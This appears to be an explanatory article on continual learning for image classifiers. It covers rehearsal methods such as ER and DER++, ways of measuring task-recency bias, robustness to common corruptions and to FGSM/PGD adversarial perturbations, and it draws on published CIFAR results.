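# Robustness and task-recency bias in continual learning: image corruptions, adversarial perturbations and rehearsal

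## What are continual learning, rehearsal, corruptions and adversarial perturbations?

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. Ordinary training of an image classifier shuffles the data so that every batch mixes images of many classes, and passes over the whole dataset many times. Neural networks depend heavily on that mixing. If a network has learned task A and then trains on task B alone, each update adjusts its weights to reduce the loss on B, which doesn't include A, and accuracy on A collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the term to experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. The same network can learn both tasks when its training interleaves them, so the forgetting is not caused by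 a lack of capacity.

The obvious solution to forgetting is to keep all the data and retrain the model on it. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, give the usual reasons against this: a robot may lack the storage, privacy law may forbid keeping patients' or clients' data, and retraining a large model for every update takes a lot of computation.

### Task sequences and the two settings

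Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Experimenters split it into five tasks of two classes each, usually in the order aeroplanes and cars, birds and cats, deer and dogs, frogs and horses, and ships and trucks. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) train a ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) on this sequence from random weights, making 50 passes over each task's images before moving on to the next task.

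At the end the network has ten outputs, one logit (the score before softmax turns scores into probabilities) for each class. What happens at test time depends on the setting. In the class-incremental setting all ten logits compete and the highest one wins. In the task-incremental setting the experimenter supplies the task number along with the image, and only that task's two logits compete. Suppose a photograph of an aeroplane gets a logit of 3 for aeroplane, 1 for car and 5 for ship. The task-incremental answer is aeroplane, which is right, and the class-incremental answer is ship, which is wrong, although the network and the image are the same. (In the domain-incremental setting the classes stay fixed while the inputs change, as when a driving system meets snow after sunshine.)

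Knowing the task number makes it much easier to predict the label. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) observe that if each task held a single class, the task number would reveal the label. They consider the class-incremental test, which withholds the task number, both harder and more practical, because a deployed system rarely has this information.

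Accuracy differs widely between the two settings. When Buzzega and colleagues trained networks with no measure against forgetting, accuracy after the fifth task was 61.02% in the task-incremental setting, where guessing gives 50%, and 19.62% in the class-incremental setting. Training on all ten classes together gave 98.31% and 92.20%. A network that classified 98% of ships and trucks, the fifth task's classes, correctly and got every other image wrong would score about 19.6% in the class-incremental setting.

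### Final accuracy and forgetting

Both of the standard measures come from one table of numbers. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. With $T$ tasks in all, the final average accuracy is

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}.$$

Forgetting compares the last row of the table with the best earlier value for each task:

$$f_j = \max_{l \in \{1,\dots,T-1\}} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}, \qquad F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} f_j.$$

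Chaudhry and colleagues, who proposed this measure in 2018, illustrate the use of the maximum with a task whose accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as training proceeds. Its forgetting is 0.3, the drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Subtracting the last accuracy from the first would give 0.2 and leave out the improvement from training on the second task.

Average accuracy and forgetting can each mislead when reported alone. A network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network with the reverse scores. A network can also show low forgetting because it learned nothing new, so the 2018 paper pairs forgetting with "intransigence", the shortfall on a new task against a network trained on all the data. In the class-incremental setting, part of the measured forgetting occurs even if the network has lost nothing, because the same aeroplane is harder to classify among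 ten classes after the fifth task than between two after the first.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsal, or experience replay (ER), restores a little of the missing mixture. The learner keeps a small memory buffer $\mathcal{M}$ of earlier examples and trains on them alongside the data $D_t$ of the current task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{M}}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big].$$

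Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities that the network with weights $\theta$ assigns to image $x$, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the buffer. Many implementations use $\lambda = 1$, as does the formula in *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023). *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) gets the same equal weighting by combining ten current images and ten buffer images in one batch.

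Equal weighting repeats each stored image many times. With a buffer of 200 images, 10,000 images in the current task, 50 passes and batches of equal size, the network sees each stored image about 2,500 times during that task. It memorises the buffer, but Chaudhry and colleagues found that this does less harm than expected. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, kept one example per digit, and moved on to rotated digits. Training on the ten stored examples alone cut accuracy on the original task from 85% to 40%. Adding the stored examples to the new task's data always gave better accuracy on the old task than the new data alone. They attribute this to the new data acting as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. The effect depends on the tasks being compatible. When the second task showed the digits almost upside down, so that a 2 could look like a 5, accuracy on the original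 task fell to 30%, lower than after training on the ten examples alone.

Even very small buffers can improve accuracy. In the same study, plain sequential training reached 40.6% on 17 tasks of five classes each from CIFAR-100 (a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10), with one pass over the data and the task number supplied. Storing one image per class raised accuracy to 56.2%, and storing 13 per class raised it to 68.5%, about the same as joint training (68.3%). Results like these made rehearsal a default. The review *Online Continual Learning* (2025) counts experience replay and its relatives among the most widely adopted methods, with 20 approaches using them.

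Reservoir sampling is the usual rule for choosing which images go into the buffer. The first $M$ images of the stream fill the $M$ slots. For each later image, number $n$ in the stream, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is at most $M$, the new image overwrites the slot with that number; otherwise the program discards it. The new image is therefore stored with probability $M/n$. An image already in the buffer stays there with probability $1 - \frac{M}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{M} = \frac{n-1}{n}$. Since it was there with probability $\frac{M}{n-1}$ before this step, it is there with probability $M/n$ afterwards. Every image in the stream so far thus has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the method doesn't require the length of the stream or the boundaries between tasks.

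For CIFAR-10 and 200 slots, this leaves about 100 images of each class after the first task and about 20 after the fifth, out of 5,000 per class in the training set. The rule balances classes only on average, so chance matters more when the buffer is very small. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the smallest buffer had 85 slots for 85 classes, and a uniform draw of that size has about a 37% chance of missing any given class. Reservoir sampling did worse there (53.1%) than rules that reserve slots for each class (56.2% to 56.6%). It caught up at about three to five images per class and led with larger buffers.

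### DER++

The most common stronger baseline is Dark Experience Replay++, or DER++, also from Buzzega and colleagues. Its buffer keeps three things for each example: the image, its label, and the logits $z$ that the network produced at the moment of storage. The loss has one term for each use of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_t + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',z')\sim\mathcal{M}}\big\lVert z' - h_\theta(x')\big\rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x'',y'')\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\ell(y'', f_\theta(x''))\big].$$

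$\mathcal{L}_t$ is the cross-entropy on the current task, and $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's present logits. The $\alpha$ term pulls present logits towards stored ones, and the $\beta$ term is ordinary rehearsal on stored labels. Setting both weights to 0.5 works well enough. Replaying logits preserves more of what the network had learned than replaying labels alone, because the logits for a picture of a cat also show how close the score for "bird" came. Dropping the $\beta$ term gives plain DER. The $\beta$ term is included because reservoir sampling picks up logits throughout training, including some from just after a change of task, when earlier training still skews them.

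DER++ was designed to prevent forgetting, but its $\alpha$ term also acts as a mild form of consistency regularisation, which matters for robustness. The program applies a new random crop and flip to each image on every replay, so the stored logits usually belong to a slightly different view of the image. Matching them penalises the network for changing its output when the image changes slightly.

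The final accuracies on the five CIFAR-10 tasks, each an average over ten runs by Buzzega and colleagues, are as follows:

| Method | Stored images | Class-incremental (%) | Task-incremental (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training only | 0 | 19.62 | 61.02 |
| ER | 200 | 44.79 | 91.19 |
| DER++ | 200 | 64.88 | 91.92 |
| ER | 500 | 57.74 | 93.61 |
| DER++ | 500 | 72.70 | 93.88 |
| ER | 5,120 | 82.47 | 96.98 |
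| DER++ | 5,120 | 85.24 | 96.12 |
| Joint training | all | 92.20 | 98.31 |

With 200 stored images, ordinary rehearsal comes within about seven points of joint training when the task number is given with the image (task-incremental), but falls 47 points short when it isn't (class-incremental). The network can still tell aeroplanes from cars, which it learned together, and most of the lost accuracy comes from confusing classes it learned at different times. DER++ mainly reduces this confusion, improving on ordinary rehearsal by 20 points in the class-incremental setting and by less than one point in the task-incremental setting. These figures are from 2020, for a network trained from scratch, and are most useful for comparison with later methods in the same set-up.

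### Common corruptions

All of those accuracies come from clean test images. Cameras also produce noisy, blurred and badly lit ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard tests for this. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
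- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognisable, which makes 75 versions of every test image. CIFAR-10-C applies them to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100. A classifier $f$'s score is its average accuracy over the corruptions $c$, or $\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$.

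The corruptions are applied only to the test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on them, because a network's performance on corruptions it has trained on reveals little about how it will handle unfamiliar ones. They supply four extra types for tuning, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some papers average over all 19 types and others over the original 15, so their averages are not interchangeable.

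Accuracy on corrupted images also differs from the drop in accuracy that corruption causes. On the ImageNet version of the test, ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet, a network from 2012, on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption added slightly more errors for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. These two measures are also easy to confuse in continual learning, because clean accuracy varies so widely between methods. A method that raises accuracy on corrupted images may do so only because it forgets less.

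Continual test-time adaptation, a neighbouring field, also uses corrupted images, but there an already trained model keeps updating itself on unlabelled test images as they arrive, normally without replay (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*). A rehearsal model, by contrast, learns from labelled data, and its weights stay fixed during the usual corruption test.

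### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image that an attacker computes to make one particular network fail, whereas a corruption such as fog does not depend on the network. A limit on the norm of $\delta$ keeps the change small. The most common limit is $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or 8 steps on the 256-level colour scale, which a person will hardly notice.

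Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, downwards. An attack follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, upwards. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible attack, since every pixel moves as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the loss. The loss is not linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

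$$x^{s+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{s} + \alpha\, \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{s}, y)\big)\Big).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel changed by more than the limit back to the nearest allowed value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Accuracy under PGD is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack could still be found.

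The same paper gives the standard defence, adversarial training, as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. In practice, the program runs PGD on each batch and then updates the weights using the perturbed images. With ten PGD steps, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, but it had access to the whole training set throughout training, which a continual learner does not. They also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

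Corruption tests measure a classifier's average-case performance, while adversarial attacks measure its worst-case performance, so a remedy for one problem need not help with the other. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found some overlap. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that stronger attacks had already broken, still made a classifier's prediction flip 41% less often between slightly different versions of the same image.

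A rehearsal model can therefore fail in three ways that its final accuracy either doesn't distinguish from other errors or doesn't measure. It can assign images of old classes to recent classes, which is the task-recency bias that Masana and colleagues list among the causes of forgetting. It can also lose accuracy when noise, blur or weather degrades the test images, or when an attacker perturbs them.

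## What is task-recency bias, and how is it measured?

Task-recency bias is the tendency of a sequentially trained classifier to predict classes from the latest tasks too often, usually relative to their share of the test set. For example, with five tasks of equal size, each task supplies a fifth of the test images, so a classifier is biased if half of its predictions are classes from the fifth task.

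Masana and colleagues distinguish task-recency bias from three other causes of forgetting. Weight drift and activation drift are changes in the network's weights and activations that can reduce accuracy on an old task even when each image comes with its task number. Inter-task confusion arises because the network never trains on the classes of all tasks together, so it may lack the features needed to distinguish, for example, an aeroplane from a ship. Task-recency bias is a difference in scale between logits learned at different times, which makes them not comparable. The logits of recent classes tend to be higher, mainly because the last updates contain many images of recent classes and few or none of older ones.

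In the earlier example of an aeroplane misclassified as a ship, the ship logit was 5 and the aeroplane logit was 3. If the logits of the last task's classes, including ship, are 3 too high on every image, subtracting 3 from them lowers the ship logit to 2, and the prediction becomes aeroplane. The features were good enough to classify the image correctly, but the standard forgetting measure counts it as forgotten.

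### Working features under a failing classifier

An image classifier of this type has two parts. A feature extractor $\phi$ turns the image into a vector of numbers, and a last layer computes one logit per class from that vector:

$$o_c(x) = w_c^\top \phi(x) + b_c.$$

All classes share the feature extractor, but each has its own weight vector $w_c$ and bias term $b_c$, so Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, suspected that the bias towards new classes came largely from the last layer. They tested this on CIFAR-100, split into five steps of 20 classes. Their baseline stored 2,000 old images and used distillation, a loss term that keeps the outputs for old classes close to those of the previous network. After each step they froze the feature extractor and retrained only the last layer on all the training images of old and new classes. Final accuracy over the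 100 classes improved by about 20%. It was still lower than with joint training, and they attributed this gap to the feature layers. They then designed BiC, which corrects the last layer's outputs.

A last layer retrained on frozen features is called a linear probe. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used probes to define a separate kind of forgetting as the drop in a probe's accuracy on an old task from one point in training to a later one. To show how this differs from ordinary forgetting, they describe a network whose features only change places. Its accuracy collapses because the old last layer now applies its weights to the wrong features, although the features contain the same information as before. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers,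 without using any method to prevent forgetting. Accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but probe accuracy fell much less and was sometimes close to that of networks trained with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

Most of those tests were task-incremental, so old and new classes never competed for a prediction. A last layer can evidently fail on old tasks without recency bias, because the features have changed and its weights no longer fit them.

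Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, compare "deep" forgetting, measured by a probe, with "shallow" forgetting, measured at the network's own output. They trained ResNets and vision transformers on three datasets, from scratch and from pretrained weights. Small rehearsal buffers were enough to prevent deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting shrank much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the difference between the two disappeared only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The difference was far smaller when each task had its own output layer, as one would expect if competition between tasks causes much of it. Their explanation also includes a problem other than recency, which is that a few stored images leave the boundary between classes underdetermined. Many boundaries separate the stored images perfectly, but most of them are in the wrong place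 for the rest of the class.

In the 2019 experiment, retraining the last layer on all the data removed its bias towards new classes, but it also supplied thousands of old images that corrected badly placed boundaries. The 20% improvement is therefore evidence that the last layer was at fault, but it probably overstates how much of the problem was recency bias. Measuring the bias itself requires checking whether the model mistakes old classes for new ones more often than the reverse.

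### The task confusion matrix

The most direct measure is a matrix with a row for each true task and a column for each predicted task. Each entry is the share of test images from the row's task that the classifier assigns to a class in the column's task. Recency bias appears as large values in the last column, which represents the most recent task. In the matrices that Masana and colleagues plot for CIFAR-100, that column has the largest values after plain sequential training, and its values are clearly smaller with 2,000 stored images.

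In *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a rehearsal network on the same five steps of 20 CIFAR-100 classes and sorted its errors at the end. The network misclassified 314 of the 2,000 test images from the newest 20 classes and 5,360 of the 8,000 from the older 80. It assigned 4,027 of those 5,360 images to the newest 20 classes. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes, only about 1,080 would have gone to the new ones.

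Visual similarity between old and new classes can't explain this either. Every class has 100 test images, so if the network confused each old class with each new class equally often in both directions, the total number of errors in each direction would be the same. But the network assigned 4,027 images from old classes to new ones and at most 314 from new classes to old ones, which leaves at least 3,713 errors that equal confusion can't account for.

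When Zhao and colleagues added distillation, confusions among old classes fell from 1,333 to 1,012, but misclassifications of old-class examples as new classes rose from 4,027 to 4,314. Distillation had improved the network's ability to tell old classes apart but made the bias worse. Final accuracy hides both changes, since it was 43.3% without distillation and 42.9% with it.

The matrix records which class had the highest logit, but not by how much. An aeroplane misclassified as a ship counts the same whether the ship logit is higher by 0.1 or by 10, although a tiny correction would fix only the first error. The matrix also doesn't separate task-recency bias from confusion between classes that look alike. On CIFAR-10, cars belong to the first task and trucks to the fifth, so a car labelled as a truck is counted in the last column whatever the reason for the error.

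### Average probability per task

A second approach uses the softmax probabilities instead of the winning class. For $N$ test images and the set of classes $Y_t$ of task $t$, the average probability is

$$\bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c\in Y_t} p_c(x_i).$$

With five equal tasks, an unbiased classifier should average about 0.2 for each. In *IMEX-Reg*, Bhat, Renjith and colleagues (2024) computed these averages for four rehearsal methods on five-task CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images. They found the most even distribution for their own method, also called IMEX-Reg.

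Equal average probabilities across tasks guarantee little about a network's predictions. With five tasks, a network that assigned each task a probability of 0.2 on every image would have exactly equal averages but could not tell the tasks apart. The averages can also be nearly equal when the predictions are heavily biased. Suppose a network has learned two classes one after the other, and gives every image a probability of 0.49 for the old class and 0.51 for the new one. It would label every image as the new class.

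Rehearsal networks are also badly overconfident. For plain rehearsal on five-task CIFAR-100, Bhat and colleagues report an average gap of 59.3 percentage points between the network's confidence and its accuracy (the expected calibration error). Probabilities that far off are a poor guide to how often the network is right, so a difference in $\bar{p}_t$ between two methods may partly reflect a difference in confidence.

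### Norms and biases of the last layer

The last layer can also be inspected without any test images. Leaving out the bias term, a logit is the product of three quantities,

$$w_c^\top \phi(x) = \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\cos\theta_c,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the class's weight vector and the image's features. For the same angle, a class with a longer weight vector gets a logit further from zero. Zhao and colleagues found roughly equal norms after the first 20 classes of CIFAR-100. After every later step, the norms of the new classes were much larger than those of the old. Masana and colleagues plotted the bias terms as well, for a rehearsal method called iCaRL, and both norms and bias terms were higher for the latest tasks.

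This check is convenient, but a large norm doesn't always mean large logits. In most networks of this type, the features can't be negative because the activation function (ReLU) sets negative values to zero. Zhao and colleagues point out that large negative weights then increase the norm while lowering the logit. For features $(1, 1)$, the weights $(1, -3)$ have a norm of about 3.2 and give a logit of −2, while the weights $(1, 1)$ have a norm of about 1.4 and give a logit of 2.

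*Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) notes that the average norm is also unreliable when a task adds few classes, because one unusual weight vector can shift it a lot. On the standard CIFAR-10 sequence, the newest task's average comes from just two vectors.

More recent experiments suggest that weight norms can fail to reflect most of the bias. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, trained DER++ on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, alongside a version that did not match the stored logits of classes learned after an image had entered the buffer. The altered version was 14.9 points less accurate. Adding a single constant to all the logits of the last task, fitted separately for each network, cut this gap to 1.8 points, so most of it came from a bias towards or against the last task. In another set of runs, equalising the tasks' average weight norms did not reduce the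 gap, which went from 15.2 to 15.7 points. (The bias terms were left unchanged, and may have carried some of the task bias.) With plain DER, the same equalisation narrowed the gap from 23.7 points to 15.1.

### Restricted accuracy and the split J = C − X

The remaining measure removes the competition between tasks by restricting predictions to a group of tasks that includes the true one and computing accuracy within that group. If the group contains only the true task, this is within-task accuracy, which equals task-incremental accuracy for a network with a single output layer. Deng and colleagues also use a coarser version with two groups, the last task and all earlier tasks together. A uniform bias towards a group doesn't affect this accuracy, because adding a constant to every logit in the group doesn't change their ranking.

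For the same reason, restricted accuracy can't detect bias by itself; it has to be read together with accuracy over all classes. The altered DER++ of Deng and colleagues was 5.0 points more accurate than the original within tasks, but 14.9 points less accurate over all classes.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, supply the theory for doing so. They write the probability of a class as a product:

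$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{task } k \mid x)\times P(\text{class } j \mid \text{task } k,\, x).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the cross-entropy loss splits into a part for finding the right task and a part for finding the right class within it. Kim and colleagues prove that the class-incremental loss is small if and only if both parts are small.

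For accuracy, the corresponding split is a subtraction. Let $J$ be class-incremental accuracy and $C$ within-task accuracy. If an image's true class has the highest logit of all classes, it also has the highest logit in its own task. Every image that counts towards $J$ therefore counts towards $C$ too. The images that count towards $C$ but not $J$ are those whose true class wins within its task and loses to a class of another task. These are the cross-task errors. With $X$ for their share of all test images,

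$$C = J + X, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = C - X.$$

Plain rehearsal on the five-task CIFAR-10 sequence with 200 stored images makes a good worked example. The comparison by Bhat and colleagues lists a class-incremental accuracy of 44.79% and a task-incremental accuracy of 91.19%, so

$$X = 91.19 - 44.79 = 46.40 \text{ points}.$$

Of 10,000 test images, about 4,479 are classified correctly, 4,640 are cross-task errors, and 881 are wrong even within their own task. Some of those 881 are also assigned to another task's classes. For example, a cat image with a higher logit for bird than for cat, and a still higher one for ship, would be wrong with or without the task number. $X$ is therefore smaller than the total number of images assigned to the wrong task in a confusion matrix.

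The same subtraction works for other methods in that comparison:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Stored images | $C$ (%) | $J$ (%) | $X$ (points) | $X/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential only | 0 | 61.02 | 19.62 | 41.40 | 68% |
| ER | 200 | 91.19 | 44.79 | 46.40 | 51% |
| ER | 500 | 93.61 | 57.74 | 35.87 | 38% |
| DER++ | 200 | 91.92 | 64.88 | 27.04 | 29% |
| Joint training | all | 98.31 | 92.20 | 6.11 | 6% |

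$X$ is larger for rehearsal with 200 images than for sequential training, even though sequential training has by far the stronger bias. This is because rehearsal raises $C$ by 30 points, so there are many more images that the network can classify correctly within their task but may assign to another task. Dividing $X$ by $C$ corrects for this by giving the fraction of such images assigned to another task, which is 68% for sequential training and 51% for rehearsal.

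$X$ is an upper bound on the damage done by the bias, not an estimate of it. Joint training has no recent tasks, yet its $X$ is 6.11 points. Cats and dogs belong to different tasks in this sequence, and a network that confuses them equally in both directions makes cross-task errors without favouring either task. These symmetric confusions add more to $X$ as the number of classes grows. For joint training, the figures from Bhat and colleagues give an $X$ of 15.63 points on five-task CIFAR-100 and 22.05 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. A rehearsal network has weaker features than a jointly trained one, so it probably makes symmetric confusions even more often.

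We can estimate how much of $X$ is bias by removing a simple form of the bias and measuring the change in $J$. Deng and colleagues do this with a single constant, chosen so that the average probability of the last task equals that task's known share of the images, which is 10% with ten equal tasks. The constant doesn't change within-task accuracy, so any gain in $J$ is an equal fall in $X$. For plain rehearsal on ten-task CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, it raised $J$ from 21.8% to 36.0%, so at least 14.2 points of $X$ were correctable bias. The true amount may be higher, because one constant can't correct a bias towards the eighth task over the second. But 36.0% is still only about half of the 70.56% that Bhat and colleagues list for joint training on the same 100 classes, so a uniform bias towards the last task is far from the whole problem.

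The result also depends on knowing what share of the test images comes from the last task. Deng and colleagues reweighted the test images for their DER++ networks to raise this share from 10% to 50%, and a constant fitted to the original share then lowered accuracy by 6.1 to 7.6 points.

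## Why do rehearsal models still favour recent classes?

Rehearsal puts old images back into every batch, but usually far fewer per class than the current task supplies. Under the cross-entropy loss, classes with more images in the batch end up with higher logits.

### The gradient on a logit

For an image of class $y$, the loss is $\ell = -\ln p_y = -o_y + \ln\sum_j e^{o_j}$, where $o_j$ is the logit of class $j$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

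$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y,\\ p_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With gradient descent, each image raises the logit of its own class and lowers all the others. The gradients from one image sum to zero across the logits, so the total decrease equals the increase. A class with few images in the batch therefore has its logit raised by few images and lowered by many.

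For a worked example, take the fifth task of the CIFAR-10 sequence and the batches of 32 current and 32 replayed images that Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, use. The current images are 16 ships and 16 trucks. At the start of the task the replayed images come from the eight old classes, about four from each. Suppose the network gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image. The summed gradients are then

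$$\text{ship: } 16(0.1-1) + 48(0.1) = -9.6, \qquad \text{aeroplane: } 4(0.1-1) + 60(0.1) = +2.4.$$

The step raises the logits for ship and truck and lowers those of all eight old classes.

A network that has just finished the fourth task doesn't make uniform predictions. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) point out in *Rehearsal revealed* that its loss on the stored images is close to zero, so $p_y - 1$ is also close to zero and these images contribute almost nothing to the update. The new images start with a high loss and dominate it. (Adversarial perturbations enlarge the same gradient, because they lower $p_y$.) In the extreme case, the network classifies every stored image with certainty and, for each image of a ship or truck, spreads its probability evenly over the eight old classes. The gradient is then −16 for each new class and +4 for each old one. Even a batch with equal numbers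 from all ten classes would give −6.4 and +1.6. This initial imbalance shrinks as the loss on new images falls and the loss on stored images rises.

The same imbalance carries over to the last layer's weights, whose gradient for class $k$ is $(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y])\,\phi(x)$. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* that ReLU features are never negative, so an image of any other class can only lower the weights of class $k$. They trained a rehearsal network on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images and found that mean weights were much larger for new classes than for old ones, and that the gap grew as tasks accumulated. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (Shen, Jie and colleagues, 2022) reports much higher average logits for the task just learned than for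 earlier ones on five-task CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images.

### What class frequencies do on their own

These pushes stop when they balance. Over many batches, the gradient on a logit averages zero once the network's average probability for the class equals the class's share of the training images. If the features carried no information at all, the network would settle at 16/64 = 0.25 for ship and 4/64 = 0.0625 for aeroplane. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, so the ship logit would be higher by

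$$\ln\frac{0.25}{0.0625} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

This offset remains even when the features are informative. By Bayes' rule, $P(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. Huang and colleagues use this to split the logit of a well-trained classifier into two terms, one for how well the image fits the class and the other, $\ln P(y)$, for how common the class was in training. Suppose a blurry photograph fits aeroplanes three times as well as it fits ships, but ships are four times as common in the training batches. Of these two classes, the network gives ship a probability of 4/7, or 57%. That is correct for an image drawn from the training batches, but in a test set with equal classes the photograph is more likely to show an aeroplane. A photograph that fits aeroplanes a hundred times better is still classified as an aeroplane, so the offset changes the predicted class only for fairly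 ambiguous images.

The offset grows with the number of tasks. If half of each batch comes from the current task and all $T$ tasks have the same number of classes, the offset is $\ln(T-1)$, or about 2.2 for ten tasks and 2.9 for twenty. Reservoir sampling increases it slightly because it also stores images from the current task. By the end of the fifth task, the 32 replayed images cover all ten classes, so a batch has about 19.2 ships and 3.2 aeroplanes, and the offset is $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$.

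In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with plain rehearsal on ten-task CIFAR-100 assigned about 38% of the test images to the newest task, although only 10% belonged to it. Frequency clearly explains much of this bias, but it can't be the only cause of the lost accuracy, because Deng and colleagues recovered only part of that accuracy by fitting a constant to the last task's logits.

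### Overfitting to a few stored images

Giving each class the same number of images per batch would remove the frequency offset, but an old class would still have far fewer distinct images. With 200 slots, the buffer holds about 25 aeroplanes when the fifth task begins, while the training set contains 5,000 ships. Each stored aeroplane is drawn 50 times as often as any one ship in the 32 + 32 batch, and balanced batches would raise this to 200 times.

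Verwimp and colleagues examined the effect of this repetition by training networks on sequences of five tasks, with ten new and ten stored images in each batch. They compared the loss on the first task's stored images with the loss on its test images. On Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 100 stored images per task, the loss on the stored images was about zero after both the second and the fifth task, but the loss on the test images had risen.

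One study explains this bias by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. It measured the first task's test loss along a straight line from the weights after that task to the weights after a later one, and found that the loss rose steadily, with no barrier in between. The study concludes that rehearsal keeps the network in the low-loss region it reached on the first task. However, training on the new task pulls the weights to the edge of that region, and the stored images give a poor estimate of where the edge is. The final weights therefore have a low loss on the stored images but lie on the steep slope for the rest of the old task.

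This would also explain why the regularising effect that Chaudhry and colleagues found depends on the tasks being related. According to Verwimp and colleagues, dissimilar tasks pull the network towards the edge.

To test the explanation, they added up to 20 updates on stored images alone at the end of each task, which should move the weights back from the edge. With 100 stored images in total, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on handwritten digits and from 25.7% to 29.8% on Mini-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 46.7% to 47.4%, which is within the variation between runs. Updating on stored images alone also removes the surplus of new images, which weakens the evidence for overfitting because some of the improvement may have come from correcting the class frequencies.

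A larger buffer reduces repetition, but not every theoretical model predicts that it also reduces forgetting. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) derives cases in which the error on old tasks falls and then rises as more examples are stored. Its model is a linear regression without competing classes, so the result doesn't bear directly on recency bias.

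### Gradients on stored and on full data

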